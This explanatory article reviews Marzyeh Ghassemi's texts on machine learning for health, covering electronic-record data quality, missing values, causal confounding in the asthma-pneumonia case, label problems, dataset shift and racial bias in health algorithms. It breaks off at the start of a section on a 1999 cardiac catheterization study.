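# Marzyeh Ghassemi on rigor in machine learning for health: data, labels and evaluation

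## Ghassemi's three texts and the data they concern

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning for health. Researchers in this field train computer models on data from past patients to predict something about new ones, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying in hospital. Such a model can score well on stored records and still give wrong or useless answers on a ward. Between 2019 and 2022, Ghassemi and several co-authors published three short texts on how this happens. The texts offer advice and warnings to people who train models on hospital data. None of them reports a new experiment, so their arguments depend on their examples and the studies they cite.

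Ghassemi earned a master's degree at Oxford in 2011 and a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 2017. She then joined the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre there, and later returned to MIT, where she is now an associate professor. *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, the biography on the website of her research group, Healthy ML, also lists her as founder of the Association for Health Learning and Inference, a non-profit that runs two academic conferences in the field.

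Ghassemi became interested in what can go wrong during her doctorate. In *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time* (Jarvis, 2024), she says the habit at the time was to give a model all the available data. Work on images had shown that a neural network could find the useful patterns without a person choosing them. Then Leo Celi, an intensive-care doctor and MIT researcher on her thesis committee, asked whether she had checked how her models did for patients of different genders, insurance types and self-reported races. She had only looked at the average over all patients. When she checked, she found gaps. In *The downside of machine learning in health care* (Nadis, 2022), she names Black women among the groups for whom models often did worse. She also says that she had not seen that "health disparities would translate directly to model disparities", and that she was fairly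 sure many colleagues had not seen it either. That remark probably explains her advisory writing better than anything else on record, because the check needed to be written down if a doctoral student at MIT could get to the end of a thesis without running it.

### A comment, a review and a perspective

The shortest of the three texts is *Practical guidance on artificial intelligence for health-care data* (2019), a three-page comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Ghassemi wrote it with Tristan Naumann of Microsoft Research, Peter Schulam of Johns Hopkins, Andrew Beam of Harvard, Irene Chen of MIT and Rajesh Ranganath of New York University. Addressing both clinicians and AI researchers, they mainly argue that methods from elsewhere in AI run into trouble when applied directly to medical data, because of how those data arise, and that the two groups have to work out the fixes together.

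The same six people had already posted a longer review as a preprint in 2018, which the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) published in 2020 as *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*. It is a primer for machine-learning researchers who are new to medicine. They warn that medical records label diseases poorly, that one diagnosis can cover several underlying conditions, and that healthy people hardly appear in the data. Much of the review lists open research problems that follow from these limitations, including how to separate cause from correlation and how to keep a model accurate when patients and treatments change.

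The third text, *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022), is a perspective, or extended opinion article, in the data-science journal *Patterns*. Ghassemi wrote it with a different co-author, Elaine Nsoesie, a computational epidemiologist at Boston University who studies health inequity. They argue that machine-learning researchers, themselves included, have sometimes treated the contents of medical records as fact, even though the devices, diagnoses and treatment decisions behind those records carry a long history of discrimination. A model that learns from such data will repeat the discrimination or make it worse.

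The changed meaning of "bias" shows how far the emphasis moved. In the 2019 comment, data are biased when they give a lopsided sample of the patient's condition, for instance because a doctor who suspects a disease records mainly what supports the suspicion. Ghassemi and Nsoesie define bias as the neglect, stereotypes, beliefs and actions that create or promote health disparities. A statistician could hardly measure this second kind of bias without knowing some history, though they could measure the first.

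Ghassemi's concern with bias predates the 2022 article, so the dates do not fit a change of mind between 2019 and 2022. Celi put his question to her before she graduated in 2017, earlier than any of the three texts. The AMIA review already warns that models trained on existing practice can amplify the biases of medicine, though it adds that nobody had yet observed the resulting feedback loops in health care. The 2022 article expands that paragraph into its whole subject, probably in part because of Nsoesie's expertise. The article is also harsher than Ghassemi's account of it. In the interview with Nadis, she faults people, who "generate bad data sometimes because they are not perfect", and says the aim was not to scare engineers away from medicine. The article puts much of the blame on institutions and policies, which better-behaved individuals would not fix.

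Her group, Healthy ML, has continued to work on this theme. In 2026 it announced an article in *Cell* on common failures in medical AI and a position paper on what benchmarks fail to measure.

### What a model learns from

Most of these models come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that already include the answer. Suppose a hospital wants early warning of which intensive-care patients are likely to die. A researcher gathers several thousand past stays and turns each into a row of numbers. The inputs, called features, are the patient's age, the lowest blood pressure on the first day and the latest blood results. The label is the answer to predict, in this case whether the patient died in hospital. The training algorithm starts with arbitrary settings for the model. It then predicts the label for each row, measures how far off the predictions were and adjusts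 the settings to reduce the total error. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling. The researcher then tests the finished model on rows kept back from training and reports how often it was right.

The algorithm learns only from patient records. If doctors recorded a wrong diagnosis, training rewards the model for reproducing it. The test data usually come from the same hospital and contain the same mistakes, so reproducing them also raises the test score. A high score therefore shows that the model predicts the record well. How well it predicts the patient's condition depends on how closely the record matches that condition, which the score doesn't measure. Computer vision mostly avoids this problem because, as Ghassemi told Nadis, practically everyone agrees that a dog is a dog, while doctors from the same medical school often disagree about a diagnosis.

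In hospitals the rows come from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient for care and billing, not for research. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, including Celi, 2023) describes a public research database of such records. It covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019, with names and other identifiers removed. One part contains hospital-wide data: laboratory results, bacterial cultures, drug orders, the doses nurses actually gave, moves between wards, and bills. Another comes from the intensive-care bedside and contains infusions, fluid outputs and charted observations. The last contains the free text of discharge summaries and radiology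 reports.

Several of these items are less reliable than they look. The diagnoses in the database are billing codes, up to 39 for a single stay, which professional coders assign after reading the signed notes. The codes are listed in rough order of importance, but Johnson and colleagues caution researchers about using this order, since the billing department has little incentive to get it exactly right. Even death, about the most certain label in medicine, took some work to establish. The hospital had records of patients who died there, but for deaths elsewhere the team had to match its patients to the Massachusetts death register by name, birth date and social security number, and it accepted some matches in which the first name agreed only approximately.

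All three of Ghassemi's texts rest on the premise that people filled in files like these while looking after patients, not to train models. Nobody in the field disputes this. Johnson and colleagues call the quality of data collection "understandably peripheral" to giving good care. "Understandably" is fair, because a nurse who skips an entry to attend to a patient has the right priorities, even if the gap later causes problems in a training set. The long-term remedy in the 2019 comment is to collect data for research from the start, as the UK Biobank and the All of Us programme in the United States do. The authors expect this to relieve many of the problems but not all. One limit is that those programmes recruit volunteers, while a model meant for intensive care still has to learn from intensive-care records.

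### Signals, tests and notes

The premise applies differently to different kinds of data. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues discuss each kind in turn, from monitor signals sampled every thousandth of a second to demographic details that hardly change.

Bedside monitors come closest to what an engineer would want, because they record with little human involvement. But each one gives only a narrow view of the patient, and the signal is full of artifacts, which are readings caused by the equipment rather than the body. A sensor that slips off a finger, for example, can record a fall in oxygen that never happened. The comment's example is the electrocardiogram, which picks up the heart's small voltages through electrodes on the skin. American mains electricity alternates 60 times a second, and some of it leaks into the recording, so researchers have to filter out the 60 Hz component before they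 use the trace. (European mains run at 50 Hz, so the same filter wouldn't remove the interference there.) This is the most benign problem in the comment, because the cause is known, the frequency is fixed, and the interference is unrelated to how ill the patient is.

That last point fails for laboratory tests, scans and vital signs, because a person decides when to take them. The comment gives the example of a blood test at two in the morning. Staff would wake a patient at that hour only if the patient were very ill, so the time of the test can reveal more than the result. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, explains that staff normally draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, and that patients with alarming symptoms are tested outside that window.

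The evidence behind the two-in-the-morning example is good. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well the result predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later with how well the hour, weekday and frequency of the orders did. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests compared. In *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026), Celi makes the much stronger claim that models end up learning how hospitals collect data, and from whom, and nothing about the disease. The Boston figures don't support that claim. For 56 tests timing was no better than the result, and timing itself carries information about illness, since it reflects a clinician's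 judgement that something was wrong. But that judgement depends on a particular hospital's staff and routines, so a model that relies on it may not work elsewhere.

Clinical notes are the most difficult data the comment discusses. Doctors and nurses write them for colleagues who know the context, and the notes contain misspellings, many acronyms and passages pasted from earlier notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation, about half of it the writer's own and half a colleague's. They suspect that copying is a sensible adaptation to the way record systems work. If an observation appears ten times because it was copied, a model can count it as ten separate observations, whether or not it was correct.

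The comment's best-known example concerns the term "T2", which means a tumour stage in cancer medicine and a type of magnetic resonance image (MRI) in radiology. A program trained on a large body of medical text might find "T2" in the notes of a child with autism who has had a scan, and list the child as a cancer patient. The comment describes these scans as a means of diagnosing autism, which is not quite right, though the program could make the same mistake whatever the scan was for. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and development, and use scans mainly to look for other conditions.

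The T2 example is now dated as an account of what computers cannot do. Three years later, *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) presented a language model built at Google that processes a whole snippet at once and expands every abbreviation in it. The researchers replaced full terms with abbreviations in health pages from the public web and trained the model to restore the originals. In "45 yo m pt with chronic lbp who failed pt", for instance, the model can expand the first "pt" to "patient" and the second to "physical therapy". It detected and correctly expanded 97.6% of abbreviations, compared with 88.7% for board-certified physicians.

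*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 language models could identify a patient's diseases from an entire note, using 380 notes from two American hospitals and a list of 29 conditions. The study used notes because billing codes often leave out secondary diagnoses. The best model reached an F1 score of 72.5%, a measure that combines the share of its reported conditions that were correct with the share of true conditions it found. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do. The answer key is a more lasting problem. One person labelled each note, a medical student at one hospital and a first-year radiology resident for the other, both supervised by a senior radiologist. A condition may show up in a note only as a drug or a blood value, and two careful readers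 could disagree about whether that amounts to "weight loss" or a "fluid and electrolyte disorder". Some of the models' errors may be disagreements of this sort, which a stronger model would continue to produce.

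## How medical care shapes the records a model learns from

The blood test at two in the morning is one example of a general problem. Doctors choose whom to treat, what to measure and what to write down, so a patient's record reflects the doctors' decisions as well as the illness. In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem in relation to causality, missing data and change over time. Mistakes about causality are probably the most dangerous, because a model can get the direction of a risk wrong and still score well.

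### Treatment that hides a risk

The review's example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable if-then rules, and according to one of these, patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home people who badly needed that care.

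The following figures, which are invented, show how this can happen without a single error in the data.

| | Deaths under intensive care | Deaths under ordinary care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| No asthma | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,130 of 10,000 (11.3%) |

Asthmatic patients do worse than the others at each level of care, but they do better overall because 90% of them get intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the relationship between two variables can reverse when a third is taken into account. A model given only asthma status will predict 7.4% and 11.3% for the two groups. These predictions are accurate as long as patients keep getting the usual care, but they are useless for deciding who should get intensive care.

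Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a model that is also given the level of care may learn the true direction of the risk, as it would in the table. But the pneumonia model was meant to run before admission, when nobody had yet chosen the level of care, so it would have had to predict what would happen under each option. For example, if asthmatic patients had received intensive care as rarely as everyone else, then going by the table, 18.6% of them would have died (a tenth with a 6% risk and the rest with a 20% risk).

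That 18.6% is a causal claim, and it holds only if the 100 asthmatic patients in ordinary care were otherwise like the 900. If doctors kept those 100 out of intensive care because they were already dying of something else, intensive care might have done nothing for asthmatic patients, and the table would look the same. A million more patients from the same hospitals would make the four death rates more precise but wouldn't help decide between these explanations. This is why, according to the review, causal answers need strong assumptions that nobody can check statistically. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the doctors' reasons or a trial that assigns care at random.

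The pneumonia project used a cruder remedy. The team passed over its most accurate model, a neural network, and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. On one dataset, the network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Logistic regression had learned the asthma effect too, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The team could also have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

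Caruana and colleagues later showed that readable models need not be less accurate. On 14,199 of the project's patients, a model that draws a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above the less readable methods they tried. Asthma again looked protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. This remedy fails when a misleading curve doesn't surprise the expert checking it. If good treatment had only halved the apparent risk from asthma instead of reversing it, the curve would have looked plausible and might well have gone uncorrected.

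### Tests that nobody ordered

The pneumonia data also illustrate the problem of missing values. The dataset contained a zero wherever staff had not measured something or had assumed it was normal, so 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The model also associated a missing result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, with a lower risk of death, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked well.

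Missingness, the pattern of absent measurements and the reasons for it, comes in three standard kinds. Ghassemi and colleagues illustrate them with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen:

- *Missing completely at random*: every value has the same chance of being absent. A power cut wipes out some lactate results. Analysts can drop the incomplete records without biasing the answer, though they lose data.
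- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on things the record contains. Nurses measure lactate less often in patients with traumatic injuries, and the record shows who had an injury. Analysts can correct for this by giving some patients more weight or by estimating the absent values from the recorded ones.
- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on the absent value itself, or on something else that nobody recorded. Nurses skip the test when they expect an unremarkable result. The gap is then informative, and the usual corrections fail.

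An analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because that depends on the missing values themselves. Here too, the analyst needs to know how the ward works. Some gaps reflect unequal access to care.

In the Boston study of test timing, Agniel and colleagues picked one test of each type at random for each patient and checked how much its result or timing added to a prediction of survival based on age, sex and race. For 233 of 272 tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with survival. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

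The effect is clearest in white blood cell counts. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at four in the morning, compared with 91.4% among patients with an abnormally high count at four in the afternoon. Outpatients rarely give blood at four in the morning, so the hour partly reflects whether a patient was already in hospital, but the setting explained only some of the difference.

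Timing predicted better than the result for 118 of 174 tests, but "timing" there included the gap since the patient's previous test, which was the best single predictor more often than anything else. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the hour of the test was the best single predictor for 104 of 248 tests and the result for 106. For lactate and troponin, the two tests in the review's examples, the result predicted better than the timing, although a model with both did better than either alone.

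Troponin-T is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and doctors commonly measure it only when they think a heart attack is probable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital tests 100 of its 1,000 patients. Thirty of those 100 have had a heart attack, and so have two of the 900 who weren't tested. A modeller who assumes the other results are missing completely at random will treat the 100 as a representative sample, and the model will learn a heart attack rate of 30%. If the hospital then tests everyone, the model will predict 300 heart attacks when there were only 32. A realistic model would also use the troponin level, which would be normal in most of the new patients, so its error would be smaller, but it would still start from a rate that is far too high.

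Ghassemi and colleagues recommend giving the model an indicator of which values are missing, because this provides the most information for its predictions. In the invented hospital, the model then learns a risk of 30% for tested patients and about 0.2% for untested ones, and correctly predicts 32 heart attacks. But once the hospital tests everyone, every patient counts as "tested" and the prediction jumps back to 300. The review warns about models that break when measurement habits change, and the indicator alone doesn't prevent this. The model also needs the recorded reasons for testing, such as chest pain, and even these fail where the doctor acted on something that nobody wrote down.

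Whether a model should use ordering habits depends on when it is supposed to help. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early sepsis model from the record-software company Epic had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The model seems to have been useful mainly once staff already suspected sepsis. The doctors' orders were in the record when the model made its prediction, so this is not label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

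An updated version of the Epic model hardly has the problem. Its AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The two comparisons used different cut-offs, and Yang and colleagues caution that a cut-off also changes which patients and predictions count, so the size of a drop doesn't measure how much a model depends on clinicians' decisions. They advise testing a model at the stage of care where it will be used, which mostly resolves the tension in the review. A tool that ranks patients whom doctors already suspect can fairly use ordering habits as evidence, provided the hospital rechecks it when those habits change, but a tool meant to raise the first suspicion has to work before the orders are placed.

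### Records that go out of date

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Changes in medical practice can cause it. Doctors once believed that oestrogen protected menopausal women's hearts and routinely prescribed hormone therapy to prevent heart disease, until large trials found either no benefit or more cardiac events. A model trained on the earlier patients would have learned from a population that no longer existed. Changes in people's behaviour can also cause dataset shift. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, was very successful at first but later overestimated flu year after year because people had changed how they searched. Moving a model between hospitals has a similar effect, since patients, equipment and software differ. *Practical guidance* gives the example of a model from an urban hospital that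 fails in a rural one.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), a team that included Ghassemi and Naumann, measured the effect of time in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. They used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. To protect privacy, its public release shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the next century. Researchers therefore mixed all the years together, so a model could be trained on patients from 2011 and tested on patients from 2003. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years for 21,877 intensive-care stays. From the first 24 hours of each stay, they predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days. In the main comparison, they retrained the models for each new year on all the years before it.

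In 2008 the hospital changed its record software, and heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. In a model that used the raw item numbers, the column it had been trained on went blank and the readings appeared in a new one. The AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers then merged the 181 raw items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same column. The random forest's largest fall shrank to 0.06 for predicting death, and from 0.10 to 0.03 for predicting long stays.

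The 0.29 figure mostly measures the effect of a software migration and is weak evidence about medicine. With the columns merged, mixing the years overstated the random forest's performance by less than 0.02, a smaller problem than the hormone example would suggest. However, the result comes from one hospital and from tasks easy enough that one year of training data did nearly as well as ten. One of the neural networks still lost 0.13 with the merged columns. The experiment also weakens the case for a remedy in the review, which concludes from Google Flu Trends that models should keep updating. The models in this experiment were updated every year, and most were still slow to recover after the switch.

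Newer evidence from deployed systems also points to missing data, more than changes in patients, as the reason accuracy declines. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged systems at a large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four lost accuracy. The sepsis system's AUROC fell from 0.80 before deployment to 0.75 after the first six months, and its predicted risks diverged from the actual rates even earlier. Worse drift was associated with more missing inputs in every system, but had no clear association with changes in patient demographics in any. These are correlations in four systems, and a sudden change in patients can still matter a lot. In the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts because their pattern had changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable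 over time* (2023).

### Predictions that change later records

A model in use can itself cause dataset shift. If its predictions change how doctors treat patients, they also change the records that the next version will learn from. Ghassemi and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in health care, and they took their example from predictive policing.

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients above 10%, so this patient doesn't get one and dies. After several such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0%. A prediction can also lead to care that prevents the predicted outcome. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026),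 a model warns that a patient is likely to return to hospital, staff arrange extra follow-up, and the patient stays well. The warning then counts as a false alarm, so more effective follow-up makes the model look less accurate.

Researchers simulated how models affect later records before they studied this in clinical use. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used constructed scenarios to analyse how a model's predictions can influence later labels. The study that ACP Internist summarises used a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, and found that models predicting death or kidney injury could damage their own performance and that of other models. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied a model in clinical use and its effect on clinicians' actions and outcome labels, though their subtitle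 refers only to "the potential for contamination bias". Self-fulfilling predictions are a long-standing concern in medicine, and *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest*, a systematic review, lists them as a general limitation of research on prognosis.

Read strictly, then, the review's remark is still nearly true. It is hard to find a documented case in which a hospital retrained a model on records that the model had altered and the new version then served patients worse. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because researchers can seldom tell from a record whether a doctor acted because of an alert, and performance falls for other reasons too. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial in which 12 models made live predictions that did not feed into care. They still scored several percentage points lower than on stored data, a drop that feedback can't have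 caused.

### Short-term repairs and research data

*Practical guidance on artificial intelligence for health-care data* offers several short-term remedies, each of which addresses only part of the problem. Imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values, suits data that are missing at random. It can mislead when a doctor skipped a test for a reason nobody recorded. According to the comment, the right method depends on which data are missing.

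Synthetic data could help make up for the many records that privacy rules keep from researchers. The comment suggests training one neural network to generate artificial patients while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, with noise added to protect individuals. It acknowledges that models trained on the result might be less accurate. A more basic limit is that a faithful imitation of the pneumonia records would also contain the misleading asthma pattern. Repeatedly training on synthetic data can also make a model's output worse. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained models on the output of earlier models, and physicians judged the resulting documentation clinically useless after two generations. Adding more synthetic data did not help, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved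 the variety of cases. The comment proposes only a single generation made from real records, so this finding doesn't refute the proposal, though it does show the danger of careless reuse.

The comment also recommends that models flag cases unlike any in their training data, such as the first Zika infection in North America. Such a check would probably have caught the 2008 software change, when familiar columns suddenly went blank. It would have missed the asthma problem because the training data contained plenty of asthmatic patients with pneumonia, so the model would have made a confident prediction for the next one.

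Collecting data specifically for research, the long-term remedy, helps most with missingness. If a study measures everyone on a fixed schedule, a missing value no longer reveals what a doctor suspected. Fixed definitions would also have spared Nestor and colleagues much of their work on item numbers. But research programmes such as UK Biobank observe their volunteers and leave treatment to the volunteers' own doctors. An asthmatic volunteer who catches pneumonia still gets whatever care the local hospital gives asthmatic patients, so asthma will again falsely appear protective in the data. Assigning care at random would remove this effect, but Caruana and colleagues note that doing so is usually unethical.

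## When recorded diagnoses and measurements cannot be taken at face value

The pneumonia models predicted death, which hospitals rarely record wrongly. Most labels in health data are diagnoses, treatments or costs, and these are much less certain. In the AMIA review, Ghassemi and colleagues describe several ways such labels can mislead researchers who take them as fact.

### Wrong, shifting and leaking labels

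Sometimes the label is wrong. For example, a billing code for pneumonia may mean only that a doctor checked the patient for it, so a model trained on the code partly learns to predict which patients doctors check. One remedy in the review is phenotyping, which combines several kinds of data into a more reliable label. For pneumonia, a researcher might accept the code only if the X-ray report also describes an infection and the patient received antibiotics.

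Medical definitions also change. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has two recent definitions, RIFLE and KDIGO. Both use creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. RIFLE, the older definition, requires creatinine to rise by about 50%, while KDIGO also counts a rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours. Going by creatinine alone, a patient whose level rises from 1.2 to 1.5 in two days has the disease only under KDIGO. A model trained on RIFLE labels would look less accurate after a switch to KDIGO, even if the patients had not changed.

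Doctors may not have chosen the best treatment, so their actions can be misleading labels, even though the record lists every drug and dose. If a model suggests drug B and the doctor gave drug A, the scoring counts an error, although B might have been better for the patient, or no better and simply what another doctor would have prescribed. The label doesn't show which is true, so a perfect score would only show that the model copies the doctors in the data.

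Label leakage occurs when the inputs give away the label, even if the label is correct. The review gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts death in hospital from all the data up to the moment of death. Patients and families often decide to withdraw care at the end of a terminal illness, so the model can learn to predict death whenever staff have switched off a ventilator in the past hour. It would score well on nearly every measure but would not help anyone. Researchers can prevent this by using only data recorded well before the event. This works less well when a model predicts the final diagnosis from notes that contain the doctor's first guess, because the guess may be there from the first day. The model's accuracy may then only reflect doctors' tendency to stick to their guesses.

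*Practical guidance on artificial intelligence for health-care data* adds that experts can disagree about the right label. A blood test can verify diabetes, but heart failure covers various underlying conditions, and someone has to judge each case. (A committee chose the cut-off for diabetes, but everyone who applies it to the same result gets the same answer.) The comment suggests letting an algorithm sort patients into subtypes without using the disputed labels. This works only if the record contains the measurements that distinguish the subtypes. Established diagnostic criteria could also help, though they change over time. In the long term, the comment recommends that researchers match patients' own reports with outcomes that experts have verified.

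### How biased care could produce biased models

Ghassemi and Nsoesie argue that in practice many of these problems affect some groups of patients more than others, because medical devices, diagnoses and treatment decisions go wrong more often for those groups. Health records preserve these errors and models learn them, so using the records naively can repeat the discrimination or make it worse.

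Their best example of a faulty device is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. It is less accurate on darker skin when oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most. They quote researchers who had tested oximeters for 20 years, mostly on light-skinned people, and thought manufacturers had probably calibrated most devices on similar groups. The readings tend to be too high, so staff can miss that a patient is dangerously ill, and a model that uses the reading as a feature can make the same error.

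Some of the other devices they cite are weaker evidence for the argument. For example, manufacturers made most artificial hearts too large for many women. This is a serious medical failure, but it doesn't put false measurements in patients' records, so a model wouldn't learn anything untrue from it.

For diagnoses, they cite research on dermatology, where only 4% to 18% of example images show darker skin. They argue that this can lead doctors to miss disease in dark-skinned patients. A missed diagnosis is particularly hard to find later because the patient's record can look just like a healthy person's.

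### Cost as a stand-in for need

The strongest evidence that models pick up such differences is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, using the scores, diagnoses, test results and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015.

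At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was health-care cost, a proxy for need. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more per year. They had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, which fits the researchers' explanation that unequal access to care lowers spending on Black patients. The case supports the conclusion of Ghassemi and Nsoesie even if every cost figure was accurate, because the developers' mistake was to treat spending as a measure of illness. It also gives some support to their claim that models can make inequality worse, because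 lower past spending on Black patients led the algorithm to offer them less help in future.

A better label removed most of the problem. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients, and then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. (PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives the figure as 84%.)

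Removing personal details from a model is a less reliable fix. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco examined a tool from Epic that predicts which patients will miss an appointment so that clinics can double-book those slots. If both patients turn up, they have to share the doctor's time. The tool's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The team rebuilt it without personal information but concluded that it would still be unfair because it used past missed appointments, according to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* in Becker's Hospital Review. Someone who missed an appointment last year because they couldn't get time off work would be more likely to be double-booked this year.

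Ghassemi and Nsoesie say the study "demonstrated" that the model stayed biased, but in Becker's summary this is more of a judgement about what the remaining inputs mean. A later model described by Medical Economics (2025) also used past missed appointments, and its developers found no significant difference in performance by sex or race. The two findings are compatible because, if poorer patients really do miss more appointments, an accurate model will flag them more often. Whether that is fair depends on what the clinic does next. The San Francisco team used the predictions only to offer help. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% across 12 clinics compared with the year before, but there was no comparison group, so some of that fall could have had other causes.

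### Random and systematic errors

Ghassemi and Nsoesie also worry that human judgement is noisy because cognitive biases shape it. This treats noise and bias as one problem, but they have different remedies. If 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and clerks enter the wrong label for a random tenth of all patients, the recorded rate will be 26% in both groups (nine-tenths of the sick plus a tenth of the healthy). A model trained on these labels will predict a risk of 0.1 + 0.8*p* for a patient whose true risk is *p*. The predictions are off, but they still rank patients correctly, and anyone who knows the error rate can calculate *p* from them.

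Suppose instead that the clerks make no mistakes, but doctors miss a third of the cases in one group. The recorded rates are then 20% and 13.3%, and the model learns that the second group is healthier. Testing the model on the same hospital's data will not reveal the mistake, and neither will collecting more records.

Random errors matter less as the data grow, and having several people label each case can correct one person's mistake. Detecting systematic errors requires information from outside the process that produced them. A blood sample from an artery can show that an oximeter reads too high, and a count of patients' chronic conditions showed that the cost of their care understated their need for it.

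The article makes four recommendations:

- Researchers should stop treating labels as fact. If a clinical score underestimates how severe a condition is in Black patients, a model trained to predict that score will automate the neglect of their pain. Researchers should also break their data down by group to see who is missing, and question assumptions about biological differences.
- Clinicians and hospitals should apply "do no harm" to algorithms, by asking how each one uses patients' information and auditing it regularly.
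- Everyone who builds or uses these systems should study historical injustices in medicine and adopt anti-racist policies and practices. Developers should have training in anti-racist and decolonial methods.
- Researchers should borrow from fields that have studied bias thoroughly. Causal inference, for example, distinguishes selection bias, measurement bias and confounding, and has methods for each.

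### Checking a claim about heart patients

As an example of bias in treatment decisions, Ghassemi and Nsoesie write that doctors in a 1999 experiment were "much less likely" to recommend cardiac catheterization for Black patients than for White patients with statistically identical medical files. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

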